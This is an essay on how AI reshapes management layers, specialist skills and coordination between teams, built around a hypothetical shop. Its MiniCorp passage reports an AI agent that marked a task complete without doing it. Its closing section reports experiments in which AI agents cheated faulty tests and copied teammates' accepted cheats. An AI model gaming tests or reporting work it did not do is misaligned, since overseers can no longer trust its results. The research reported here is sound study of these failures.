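Companies have been removing management layers. In a Korn Ferry survey cited in Goldman's *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (2026), about 41% of employees said their company trimmed management layers last year. There are two more extreme examples. O'Reilly describes experiments with 50 people reporting to one supervisor, and Block appears to be the payments company that UNU's *AI Organizations Without Managers* describes as having only two or three management layers left. But companies also cut managers to save money or undo earlier hiring, so these examples don't show that AI made the layers unnecessary.

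Firm-level studies are more useful, but their findings conflict. Ewens and Giroud (2025) found in *Corporate Hierarchy* that US public firms reduced their layers after adopting AI. They reconstructed the hierarchies of more than 3,100 firms from the online résumés of 7 million employees. Farach also cites a study by Babina and colleagues in which the share of middle and senior employees fell at firms that invested in AI.

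By contrast, *Does AI Require More Managers?* describes an IESE Business School study of nearly 400 million US job vacancies from 2010 to 2022. When organizations invested more in AI, they recruited more managers, both in number and as a proportion of the workforce. They particularly wanted managers with cognitive and interpersonal skills.

These findings don't necessarily contradict each other. Vacancies show whom companies want to hire, while résumés show who works there. A company that replaces its managers with people who have different skills can advertise many management jobs and still end up with fewer managers. It can also remove a layer without reducing the number of managers, by having more of them report to the same boss. Since the vacancy data end in 2022, we can learn almost nothing from them about agents that work on their own.

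Some evidence suggests that generative AI reduces workers' need for help. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *How AI Is Redefining Managerial Roles* describes a study of programmers. The study's lead researcher, Hoffmann, says that people can now work things out without an extra layer of management. Less skilled programmers benefited more. A reduced need for help means a higher F in the formula, but the effect on the span also depends on how much more work workers take on.

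Fewer layers are not always better. The firms in the résumé data had ten layers on average. Ewens and Giroud found that more hierarchical firms had higher administrative costs but also better operating performance, longer employee tenure and more internal promotion. Flatter firms coped better with the shock of COVID-19. These are correlations, and successful firms may just be able to afford more managers. Ewens and Giroud also report that pharmaceutical companies added layers after the pandemic, which fits the knowledge-hierarchy model if the pandemic brought them many unfamiliar problems.

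### What managers do besides passing on information

A manager who mainly collects status reports and forwards instructions may have little left to do once AI maintains the shared context. Most managers also have other work, which someone still has to do if the company removes their jobs.

| Work | At the refund desk | Sign that nobody has time for it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Deciding how much fraud to accept in return for faster refunds | Clerks and agents follow targets that no longer make sense |
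| Settling conflicts | Choosing between the desk and the warehouse when both are short of staff | Small disputes reach top executives or stay unresolved |
| Judging unusual cases | Making an exception for a customer whose claim misses the deadline because she was in the hospital | Staff apply rules in cases where everyone agrees the result is wrong |
| Developing people | Going through difficult claims with a new clerk | Clerks still ask the same questions after six months |
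| Looking after the team | Noticing that a good clerk has too much work | Resignations come as a surprise |

AI may help with each of these, but someone has to tell it what the company wants. IESE Insight discusses a hiring algorithm that made bad decisions because nobody had taught it the company's principles. In that article, Talamàs argues that the same AI could hire well if skilled managers found and fixed the problem.

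*The looming AI risk* (Hoque, Sanklecha and Scade, 2026) warns that automating middle management can remove practical and ethical judgment that algorithms can't replace. *AI Automates Routine Management and Raises the Value of Leadership* (Jourdan, 2026) predicts that AI will take over more routine management than leadership, based partly on 45 interviews with executives and AI specialists. Executives have an interest in believing that leadership is hard to automate, so their opinion is weak evidence. It is still a good reason to ask, before removing a job, who will do each part of it.

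The number of layers, as well as the number of managers, affects how an organization settles conflicts. When two teams disagree, the dispute goes to the lowest-ranking manager who supervises both. If the shop removes the operations manager who supervises the refund desk and the warehouse, their disputes may go to the chief executive, who knows less about either team and has less time.

### Estimating a span and noticing a cut that went too far

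A company can estimate the span from its own records if it also counts the manager's work unrelated to questions. Suppose the refund manager works 40 hours a week and spends 8 of them on planning and on other departments. Each clerk meets 40 problems a week and, with AI, passes 10% of them to the manager. At half an hour per question, the manager spends 2 hours a week on each clerk's questions. The manager also spends 45 minutes a week with each clerk on coaching and discussing how the work is going.

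That leaves 32 hours for clerks who each need 2.75 hours, so she can supervise 11 or 12. The simple formula gave 20. If AI later answers half of the remaining questions, her span rises to about 18. Even if AI answers all of them, her span can't exceed 42 unless she also spends less time with each clerk.

A manager with 50 direct reports has 48 minutes per person in a 40-hour week. A half-hour conversation with each of them takes 25 hours, which leaves 18 minutes per person for questions, planning and meetings. This can work with experienced people who rarely need her, but with new employees she would probably stop having the conversations.

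Long hours and slow answers are the most visible signs that a company has removed too many managers. Process Excellence Network's *When flatter isn't better* describes a technology company that cut the number of managers who oversee other managers by 32%. It says overloaded managers can end up working 10 to 13 hours a day and become hard to reach, which slows the work they are trying to speed up. It also warns that teams can be too small to perform well, so adding managers isn't always the remedy.

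Clerks may ask their manager fewer questions because AI has helped them, or because the manager takes three days to reply and they have started guessing. Reversed refunds and complaints can help the shop tell which is happening, as they do when staff stop reporting exceptions. The shop can also ask clerks when they last wanted help and didn't seek it.

*Unbundle the Manager* argues that flattening saves salaries immediately but that the damage appears later. It cites Gallup figures showing that the share of managers engaged in their work fell from 31% to 22% in three years. Wider spans may have contributed, but the figures don't separate their effect from other causes.

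Because of this delay, widening spans gradually, for example by not replacing one manager who leaves, is safer than removing a whole layer at once. The shop could then wait through a busy season and train at least one group of new clerks before deciding whether to go further. If answers slow down or the new clerks don't learn, it can fill the vacant job, which is much easier than rebuilding a layer after its managers have left.

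## Redrawing specialist roles and keeping expertise

New employees learn much of their work from specialists, and AI changes specialists' jobs as well as managers'. Suppose the shop employs a technician who opens returned coffee machines, works out why they failed and writes a fault report. An AI agent can draft that report from photographs, error codes and earlier reports. The technician reads the draft, opens the machine if something seems wrong, and signs.

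The specialist's signed report relies on hybrid expertise, so its quality depends on what she knows, what the AI supplies, and how well she judges and combines the two. Her judgment matters most when she and the AI disagree.

Suppose each report answers one yes-or-no question, whether the manufacturer has to pay for the fault. Working alone, the technician is right 80% of the time and the agent 85%. If their errors are independent, both are right in 68% of cases and both are wrong in 3%, so they disagree in the other 29%. If s is the share of disagreements that she settles correctly, then

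share of correct reports = 68% + 29% × s

If she settles disagreements by flipping a coin, 82.5% of the reports are correct, which is worse than the agent alone. She has to settle more than about 59% of the disagreements correctly to do better than the agent. If she settles 90% correctly, about 94% of the reports are correct.

By the same formula, the shop would lose more if she got worse at settling disagreements than if her own accuracy fell. If her accuracy falls to 70% but she still settles 90% of disagreements correctly, 92% of the reports are correct. If her accuracy stays at 80% but she settles only 60% of disagreements correctly, 85% of the reports are correct, and the shop gains almost nothing from her work. In practice, she would probably lose both skills together, because both depend on her knowledge of machines.

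### Producing, checking and answering for the work

The technician's old job contained three kinds of work that AI can pull apart.

| Part of the job | Before AI | With AI | What she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing | She opens the machine and writes the report | The agent drafts the report | Enough practice to know how a good report comes about |
| Checking | She rereads it and tests anything odd | She compares the draft with the machine | Time, and the machine itself |
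| Answering for it | She signs, and the supplier calls her with questions | She still signs | The right to refuse |

Checking used to take a specialist little extra time because she had already seen the inside of the machine. If she starts from an agent's finished draft, she has to find out some of the same things again. If a manager allows two minutes per check because the agent drafts in seconds, the specialist has to answer for machines she hasn't examined.

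RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) reports on an editorial by Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar, who think radiologists are "stuck between distrust and dependence". According to Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology*, they propose three ways to separate the roles of AI and radiologists. In the first, AI gathers the patient's history before the radiologist interprets the image. In the second, the radiologist interprets the image and AI then drafts the report. In the third, AI handles routine cases alone and passes ambiguous or critical ones to the radiologist.

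The first two options keep the radiologist interpreting images. The third could save the most time, but she would see few ordinary images, and trainees probably need to see many of them to learn what normal looks like.

### Commercial and technical staff at Procter & Gamble

The best experiment on whether AI lets people work outside their specialty took place at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 791 of the company's professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants developed proposals for real problems in their business units during a one-day online workshop. Experts then rated the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI.

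| | Average quality, compared with one person without AI | Chance of a proposal in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | – | 5.8% |
| Two people without AI | 6.3% higher | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 9.6% higher | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 10.2% higher | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Adding a colleague to a person with AI hardly changed average quality, but pairs with AI were the only group significantly more likely than people working alone without AI to produce a top proposal. A company that wants many decent proposals could therefore have people work alone with AI, while one that needs a few excellent proposals may do better to keep people in pairs with AI.

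When people worked alone without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff proposed market-oriented ones. With AI, the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. People who rarely developed new products, working alone with AI, did about as well as pairs without AI that included someone who regularly developed them.

Concluding that the company could merge the two professions would be risky, because the experts rated written proposals and nobody had to manufacture the products. The experiment shows that AI widened what people could produce, but it provides less evidence about their ability to check it. For example, a marketing specialist with AI can propose a plausible new coating for a razor without being able to tell that it would flake off.

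One result suggests that AI may have made people worse at judging their own work. Participants came up with five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with roughly 37% for individuals and pairs with AI. Choosing at random would give 20%. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that this happened because AI tends to affirm people's ideas where a colleague might object, or because people understand an idea less deeply when AI helped to develop it. The chosen ideas were still better with AI because the average idea was better.

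The experiment ran from May to July 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are far behind current models. Most participants had little experience with AI and hardly knew their partners. Each participant worked for one day, so the experiment could not show how long-term roles would change or whether a commercial specialist who used AI for a year would learn any chemistry.

### How radiologists treated a conflicting opinion

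In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. Instead, the number of radiologists is growing, according to Knowable Magazine, and many now work with AI that reads images as well as they do or better. How they use the AI's assessments varies a lot, even within one hospital.

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied three departments of a large American teaching hospital, starting in 2019. Over ten months, they spent more than 500 hours watching 40 radiologists diagnose over 1,000 cases. In each department, radiologists formed their own opinion before clicking to see the AI's result. The result differed from their opinion in most cases and never came with an explanation.

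| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | CT scans in thin slices | Mammograms | One x-ray of the hand |
| What the AI showed | Circles around suspicious spots | Shapes around suspicious areas | An age such as 11 years 8 months |
| What radiologists did when it disagreed | Investigated each spot | Glanced at the area and usually ignored the AI | Looked at the same x-ray again |
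| Effect on the diagnosis | Regularly changed it | Rarely changed it | Rarely changed it |

Only the lung radiologists practiced what Lebovitz and colleagues call AI interrogation, relating the AI's claim to their own knowledge. They zoomed in on the marked spot, scrolled through the slices around it, changed the contrast and compared older scans. In one case, the AI marked three places that the radiologist had considered normal. After examining them, he rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis.

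This took time, a belief that the AI might see something they had missed, and evidence detailed enough to investigate. The breast radiologists lacked the time and the belief. They each evaluated over 100 patients a day, spent less than three minutes on a case, and had years of experience seeing harmless tissue marked. The bone-age radiologists mostly lacked the evidence. Beyond the x-ray, they had only a textbook with one standard image per year of age, so they could not find out why the AI had chosen 11 years and 8 months. Software could have shown which parts of the x-ray most affected the result, but the hospital had not installed it.

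Lebovitz and colleagues could not determine which department made better diagnoses, because they lacked data on patients' later outcomes. If the AI was poor, ignoring it may have been right. The study is therefore better evidence of how people work with AI than of how well they diagnose with it. The AI in the study could not give reasons for its results, while a current model can write a page of them. Those reasons may help, but a radiologist with three minutes per patient has no time to check them.

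All three departments had a person in the loop who judged first, so they would look the same on an organization chart. When the shop redraws the technician's job, it should therefore specify what she can investigate when she disagrees with the agent. She needs access to the machine itself and the tools to inspect it. If she gets only the photographs that the agent already used, she is in the same position as the bone-age radiologists.

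### What Anthropic's staff noticed

Anthropic's engineers were among the first to have AI produce much of their work. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on an August 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 of them and 200,000 records of their work with Claude Code. On average, respondents reported using Claude in 59% of their work and being 50% more productive because of it. More than half said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work.

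Staff took on a wider range of tasks. An engineer who normally works on servers built a complex user interface, and when designers asked how, he said he had just prompted Claude. Staff estimated that without Claude, nobody would have done 27% of the work it helped with, such as small tools and extra experiments.

Many engineers also asked colleagues less. One estimated that 80% to 90% of their questions now went to Claude. A senior engineer found it sad that junior people came with fewer questions, but said they got better answers and learned faster. About half of those interviewed saw no change in how their team worked together. In the European trial of a company-knowledge assistant, however, colleagues seemed to turn to specialists more. That trial is better evidence than engineers' impressions, but it tested a different kind of assistant.

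More direct evidence may come from *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration* (De Stefano and Oseguera, 2026), a registered trial with 330 freelancers. It will measure whether AI changes how often, when and why workers consult teammates and a supervisor, whom they can ask for firm-specific information. The registration does not include results.

The main worry among Anthropic's staff was losing skill. Several said that solving a hard problem by hand used to teach them how the whole system worked, and that Claude now takes them straight to the answer. Anthropic calls this a "paradox of supervision", because people need coding skill to supervise Claude and may lose it by using Claude. A security engineer recalled that Claude once proposed something clever in a dangerous way, as a talented junior engineer might, and that only an experienced person would have recognized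 the problem. Others were less concerned, including one who said their skills were definitely declining but could come back if needed.

These answers were not anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to respond. The study is most useful as a list of things to look for elsewhere.

### Fewer juniors and too much to read

In October 2026, Anthropic published a newer study that relies less on self-reports, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026). According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, its data include employment records, calendars, output and hiring scorecards, along with 17 interviews.

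By August, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote, so staff built tools to monitor the agents' work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) relays an estimate that employees spend about 22% of their time managing agents, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Employees still seem to talk to each other, though. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago.

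In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) connects this to an old finding of safety research, that automation changes people's work rather than reducing it. He also points out that agents spend more time waiting for people than working, but the study doesn't cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If keeping them busy doesn't matter, the company could run fewer agents and check them better.

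At Anthropic, junior employees fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and from 21% to 14% of technical staff, 华尔街见闻 reports. The company tripled in size over the past year, so the number of technical jobs still grew. AI probably explains part of the change, though a company growing that fast may also want experienced people for other reasons. The number of junior staff grew more slowly in roles with more complex uses of Claude, and about a third of machine-learning managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

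Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews, found few layoffs but reduced hiring at 58 companies. All 58 use Claude, so they may have adopted AI faster than most. Bot Mutiny reports that outside researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, because Anthropic published it shortly before an expected stock market listing. Some other companies describe a similar trend in layoffs and hiring.

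Hiring managers at Anthropic now put more weight on autonomy and judgment, and less on technical knowledge and implementation. Its co-founder Jack Clark says "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. But the experienced people it hires developed their intuition through years of implementation work, which juniors now do less of. One company can hire people trained elsewhere, but if most companies do this, there will eventually be too few experienced people to hire.

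### Finding fewer growths without AI

The most discussed evidence that specialists lose skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors use it to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centers in Poland that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. Afterwards, doctors did some colonoscopies with AI and some without. In the three months before the introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients examined without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were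 experienced, with over 2,000 colonoscopies each.

This before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the drop, because it had no similar centers without AI to show what else changed over those months. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but patients may have differed in other ways. Doctors may also have been more rushed, because the centers did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, far more than before.

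The colonoscopies with AI raise a further doubt, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, also below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had any AI. Lower-risk patients, a heavier workload, or doctors watching the screen less closely once they are used to AI marking it could explain both drops. If doctors were watching less closely, they may have lost a habit of attention more than any knowledge, since three months is a short time to forget what an adenoma looks like.

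In a randomized trial of how AI assistance affects learning, Anthropic had 52 mostly junior programmers learn Trio, a programming library they didn't know. Half could use an AI assistant that would write the correct code if asked. In a quiz without AI right afterwards, the AI group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had worked by hand. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things scored better than those who let it write the code, but they chose how to use it, so the better learners may simply have asked more questions. The trial covers one short task, and people might catch up with more practice.

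### Ways to keep skill

An organization can choose among four main ways to keep its specialists' skill, but there is little direct evidence for any of them.

| Method | At the shop | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | The technician records her diagnosis before she sees the draft | Three radiology departments did this, but only one made use of the AI | Most of the time the draft would have saved |
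| Periods without AI | She diagnoses some machines with the agent switched off | Polish doctors did almost half of their later colonoscopies without AI and still found fewer adenomas | Slower work, and errors the agent would have caught |
| Rotation | She alternates between opening machines, checking drafts and training others | None of these studies tested it | Handovers, and less depth in any one product |
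| Protected junior work | A new technician diagnoses some machines herself and discusses them with a senior | In the coding trial, people who worked by hand learned more | The junior's slower work and the senior's time |

Judging first also reduces automation bias, so it is probably the best choice where a mistake is expensive. For routine work, the shop can use it on a random sample. If the shop handles 100 machines a week and an unaided diagnosis takes 20 minutes, judging every machine first takes about 33 hours, while judging one in ten takes just over three. The technician shouldn't know in advance which machines are in the sample, or she may pay attention only to those.

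Some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally solve a problem without Claude to stay sharp. In medicine, this could harm the patients seen on days without AI. Practicing on finished cases with known answers is safer and also gives the specialist immediate feedback. The Polish result suggests that working without AI part of the time may not be enough to maintain skills, though the doctors there were not following a training program.

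Rotation helps only if people rotate into work they do themselves. A technician who moves from checking drafts about coffee machines to checking drafts about toasters still gets no practice writing them. The shop could have each technician spend one week in four opening machines and writing the reports.

Protecting junior work means accepting that it is inefficient. Suppose a new technician diagnoses five machines a week herself. Each takes her 50 minutes longer than checking the agent's draft would, and a senior colleague spends 20 minutes with her on it. That adds up to just under six hours of staff time a week. The agent can still explain how a pump works or ask what she has ruled out, as long as it doesn't give her the diagnosis. Her manager also has to leave these machines out of her productivity figures, or she will soon use the drafts.

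The shop should test whether any of this works, because people may not notice that they are getting worse. It can give technicians old cases without the agent's answer and compare their accuracy over time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%, it needs about 290 cases in each of the two periods it compares. One technician who does 20 cases a month would take more than a year to complete each set, but a team of ten would take about six weeks. The shop should therefore pool the results and use individual mistakes only to decide what each technician practices next.

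## Coordinating across units and learning over time

A shop with skilled technicians and accurate agents can still lose money if its teams work against each other. Suppose managers judge the sales team on orders, the warehouse on overtime, and the finance team on how little cash the shop has in stock. The shop normally sells 500 coffee machines a month, which it buys for $200 each and sells for $340. In November, sales offers a 10% discount and takes 800 orders. But finance has bought only 600 machines, which is also the most the warehouse can pack without overtime. The shop cancels 200 orders and spends $20 on handling and vouchers for each.

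| Plan for November | Machines delivered | Margin | Extra costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 500 | $70,000 | None | $70,000 |
| Discount, 600 machines in stock | 600 | $63,600 | $4,000 for cancelled orders | $59,600 |
| Discount, 800 machines in stock | 800 | $84,800 | $6,000 for overtime and storage | $78,800 |

All three teams met their targets, but the shop got the worst of the three results. The limits on stock and overtime saved $6,000 but cost $25,200 in lost margin and cancelled orders.

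Giving each team its own AI agent could make this worse, because a sales agent can change discounts every hour while finance orders stock once a month. Sankaran et al. warn that combining an algorithm with people's limited rationality increases the risk of "local rationality", where a decision makes sense for one part of an organization but not for the whole. They simulate a fictitious company that adds machine learning to its forecasting and argue for measuring the effect on the whole organization. The shop should therefore judge a forecasting agent by both its accuracy and the last column of the table.

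### A common plan, a bargain or a ruling

| | In November | What AI can contribute | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common plan | The teams agree on 800 machines before sales announces the discount | It combines their data and calculates the result of each plan | The plan goes out of date, or a team exaggerates its forecast |
| Direct bargaining | Sales pays for the overtime and storage from its own budget | It finds possible trades and shows each team's costs | Two teams make a deal that hurts a third |
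| Higher-level ruling | The head of operations decides how many machines to buy | It puts the teams' figures and objections on one page | She knows less than the teams, and they wait for her |

A common plan suits conflicts that the teams can foresee, such as those over a yearly sale. Bargaining is faster when something changes halfway through the month. A deal is possible here because the discount adds $14,800 in margin and the other two teams need only $6,000 to cover their costs. A ruling is necessary when no deal would leave every team at least as well off, or when the targets themselves are the problem.

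Someone with authority over all three teams, rather than the teams or their agents, should decide whether to change the teams' targets. AI can estimate what a target costs the shop, and that person can let it adjust orders within a range, such as 500 to 800 machines. But as in the telecommunications case, AI shouldn't change a long-term policy based on one month's results without authorization.

### When one unit finds the defect and another holds the stock

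The closest evidence on units dealing directly with each other comes from *MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which simulates an online retailer staffed entirely by AI agents. Each agent had a permanent role and a list of decisions it could propose, and an agent acting as chief executive approved or rejected the proposals. The quality engineer could detect and diagnose defects, but only the supply chain agent could put stock on hold.

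The quality engineer and the supply chain agent exchanged work directly 1,299 times, about equally in both directions. All the other busy channels had the chief executive at one end. Nobody had told the two agents to bypass the chief executive, but the quality engineer needed a hold and the supply chain agent had to report back.

Direct requests could also fail without anyone noticing. When the supply chain agent found 19 products on sale with no stock, it asked the demand agent to pause them. The demand agent sent detailed replies and marked the task as complete, but paused none of the products. Zeng and colleagues also tested ten difficult situations twice each. The company proposed and approved the right action in 11 of the 20 runs, and did part of it in another four.

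MiniCorp is only a partial guide to organizations with people. Its agents had no bonuses to protect, and they all saw the same business data, while real warehouse and finance teams often know different things. Zeng and colleagues report no comparison with a company whose quality engineer could hold inventory, so the results don't show whether dividing those two roles helped. Human organizations can still copy the precaution of closing a request only when the requested change has happened, rather than when someone has answered.

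### A manager agent that could send work back

Organizations also have to decide how much authority to give an agent that manages other agents. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, had teams of five agents write business reports about 43 laptops. Two teams covered each laptop. One team's manager could return work up to twice, while the other's could only comment. Everything else that mattered, including the AI models and the data, was the same.

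Teams whose manager could send work back used 51.5% more tokens, the units of text that determine most of an AI model's running cost. A panel of AI judges rated their reports slightly less useful, at 4.62 out of 5 compared with 4.72. First drafts were about the same in both kinds of team, but when the manager demanded a revision, the writer kept most of the text and added words like "may" and "could".

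The evidence that revision did harm is weaker than the evidence that it didn't help. Two people compared 20 pairs of reports and preferred the one from the team without authority to revise in 21 of 39 choices, close to an even split. Almost every report stated the laptop's specifications correctly, so the manager had few factual errors to catch.

The result applies most directly to agents that supervise agents, because a human writer might respond to criticism by looking for better evidence. Agachan and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI manager improved human teams' performance just by communicating with them. They recommend that a manager agent send work back only when it can verify a problem. At the shop, it could return a forecast whose figures don't add up, but not one it merely finds unconvincing.

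### March's model of organizational learning

Over time, the teams should also get better at these decisions. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguishes exploration (trying new possibilities) from exploitation (refining what already works). Organizations need both, but exploitation brings benefits sooner and more reliably, so learning from experience tends to favor it. For example, the sales team may get better at setting discounts every year without finding out whether a free repair service would sell more machines.

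March's model contains 30 facts about the world, each with a value of 1 or −1. Fifty people start with random beliefs about them, including no opinion on some. The organization has a "code", its shared set of accepted beliefs, which starts with no opinions. In each period, people adopt the code's beliefs with probability p₁ wherever they differ. The code, in turn, learns from the people who are right about more facts than it is. If most of them disagree with it about a fact, it changes with probability

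1 − (1 − p₂)^k

Here p₂ is how readily the code learns, and k is the number of these better-informed people who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. If p₂ is 0.5 and k is 3, the code has an 87.5% chance of changing.

Eventually, everyone's beliefs match the code, including its mistakes. The organization ends up knowing the most when the code learns quickly from people but people learn slowly from the code, because the code can learn only from people whose beliefs differ from it. A mix of fast and slow learners also does better than a group that all learn at the same average speed. But slow learners know less along the way, so people have little reason to choose that role.

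Newcomers can help for the same reason. They know less on average than the people they replace, but more of what they know is new to the code. When each fact had a 2% chance of changing per period and nobody left, the code's accuracy rose at first and then fell to chance level. When 10% of people left each period, the code stayed moderately accurate.

A shared context that AI maintains resembles March's code, and clerks may consult it for every claim. They would then probably adopt its beliefs faster. This helps new clerks but may leave fewer people who notice a bad rule. March's model probably exaggerates this danger because the people in it never observe the world directly, whereas real clerks see leaking machines unless the agent handles all of them.

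Agents may also need explicit instructions to explore. In one pair of MiniCorp runs, Zeng and colleagues told some agents in one company to tolerate early losses on advertising. New products rank low in search results until customers have bought them, so they need advertising to get started. Over 26 weeks, the company with this guidance spent about $1,700 on advertising and earned $1,913 in gross profit after advertising costs. The company without it spent about $50 and lost $7. These figures exclude refunds and overheads, and a single pair of simulated runs could be unusual.

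### Whether machine learning adds variety or removes it

Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022), in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, expect machine learning to reduce what an organization learns. People who handle cases develop different methods and learn about causes and context. A model trained on past decisions replaces this variety with a narrow set of statistical criteria. In hiring, for example, it can choose five of 100 applicants in seconds but may reject an excellent one who doesn't fit the pattern. The organization then risks "learning myopia", which is too much focus on the here and now.

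Balasubramanian and colleagues propose a theory but do not measure the effect. In *AI and Machine Learning*, Balasubramanian (2024) also notes that the research did not consider generative AI, which might absorb more of people's experience.

Sturm (2023), in *Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance*, reports more favorable results from simulations. Machine learning could take over some of the exploration, so people had less need to pursue unorthodox ideas. Coordinating human and machine learning mostly helped, but could do harm under certain conditions. In a changing environment, relying on the machine's knowledge could help, but the organization had to invest heavily in setting up the system and coordinating it with people.

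Sturm also studied a real group of traders who worked with a trading system that learned from its results. The traders and the system learned from each other, and together they did better than either alone. This is a single case, and the improvement depended on organizing the roles and the exchange of knowledge well.

The two views may differ partly because they describe different kinds of learning. An agent that copies the refunds clerks approved last year can't discover a better refund policy, while a trading system can try something new and soon see whether it made money. Refunds are probably somewhere in between, because the shop learns quickly what a refund cost but may wait a year to find out whether the customer came back.

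### Decisions that distort the next forecast

The cancelled orders in November can cause another mistake a year later. If the forecasting agent learns from deliveries, it records demand for 600 machines, although 800 customers ordered one. Finance buys 600 again, the shop sells all of them, and the forecast looks correct. If the website hides a machine as soon as it sells out, even the order data will show only 600. The agent needs data on when the machine was out of stock, so that it doesn't count those days as having no demand.

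When the shop pays a refund claim, the machine comes back and a technician can check it, but the shop usually learns nothing more about claims the agent refuses. It therefore has to check some refused claims on purpose, just as it has to check some unescalated cases when an agent gets feedback only on the ones it escalates.

Suppose the agent refuses 100 claims a week, and the shop asks five of those customers, chosen at random, to send in their machines anyway. After 20 weeks, it has examined 100 machines. If 30 of them have the fault the customer described, the agent has probably refused about 600 valid claims out of 2,000, give or take 180. The check requires postage and the technician's time, but the shop could not have found the problem from the refund data alone.

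### Five planners with the same advice

AI advice can also make people's opinions more alike. If n people's errors are equally large on average and have a correlation of ρ with each other, then averaging their estimates reduces random error only as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. Five planners with independent errors count as five. If they all start from the same AI forecast and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they count as about 1.7, and even 50 of them would count as fewer than two.

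Using more agents has the same limit. Liu argues that adding agents to a debate brings little further benefit unless the agents draw on independent models, tools or evidence. As with refund claims, it helps to collect people's forecasts before they see the agent's.

### The Habermas Machine

AI can also work with disagreements that people have already expressed. The best-known test is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the top statements. Members vote on these, criticize the winner and vote again on revised versions. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

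Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator with 5,734 people in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, though the preference was modest, at just over 56% according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). They also rated its statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups that used the AI mediator were less divided afterwards, while groups that only shared their opinions were not.

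Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the machine first weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion, then gave minority views extra weight after people had written their critiques. Participants also have less to gain from exaggerating, because the machine counts rankings rather than the strength of people's feelings. This would be useful in a budget dispute where every team calls its request urgent.

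These experiments measured whether people agreed, not whether they were right. The three teams could all endorse a statement about November and still misjudge how many machines customers want. By March's reasoning, their agreement could make the mistake harder to find later. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also discusses an argument by Volpe that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in deliberation, and that Habermas did not make consensus the goal. A company that uses such a system should keep the remaining objections next to the agreed statement.

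More recent work suggests two practical obstacles. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were skeptical of AI. The study did not examine the quality of the AI's contributions, so good experiences might change people's minds. The other obstacle is time, because people still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. An AI representing warehouse staff could negotiate overnight, but it would miss anything they had not thought to tell it.

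### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

A shared record can spread bad practices as well as good ones. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which 20,111 AI agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. Their instructions were not to cheat and to report a task they couldn't complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

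The table combines results from several of the experiments, all with the same AI model.

| What agents saw from their teammates | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An unmarked cheat, with a warning from an honest agent | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, with the same warning | 82% |

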